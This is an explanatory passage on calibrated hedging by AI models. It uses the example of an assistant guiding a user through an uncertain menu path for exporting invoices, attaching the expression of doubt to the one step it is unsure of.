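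An assistant can make a hedge more informative without making it rarer, by attaching it to the doubtful step. Suppose a user wants to export invoices from a little-known accounting program. The assistant is 99% sure of the first menu, 97% sure of the second if the first is right, and 60% sure of the export command if both are:

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.60 ≈ 0.58

"I'm not sure about this path" would be accurate, but it would cast doubt on two steps that are almost certainly right. If the command was missing, the user wouldn't know whether they had made a mistake earlier. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allows for a more precise hedge, suggesting a qualifier near the uncertain part of a reply or at the end. For a menu path, it's better to put the qualifier near the uncertain part, because a user who follows the steps while reading may look for the command and fail to find it before reaching the end.

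If the assistant has no search tool, its full reply could be:

> You can start by opening Sales, then Invoices. I'm not sure the program can export invoices, but if it can, the command is probably in the File menu on that screen. If you don't see Export there, I wouldn't search the other menus. You could send me a screenshot of the File menu or look up "export invoices" on the company's support site.

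The first sentence contains no hedge because the assistant has little doubt about those steps. The second separates two doubts that OpenAI's support bot had combined in its reply to Ray: where the command is, and whether it exists. It also uses "I'm not sure", the kind of first-person wording that worked in Kim's experiment. With the rest of the answer, a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to open one menu.

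To write this reply, the assistant needs a separate estimate for each step, but current methods mostly judge whole answers. Assessing each label in a drafted path might supply these estimates, though nobody appears to have tested this on menus. The estimate for the last step is the most likely to be too high, because so many programs have an Export command under File. If the user reports that the File menu has no such item, the assistant should say that the program may not be able to export invoices, and suggest another menu only if it has found a page that names one.
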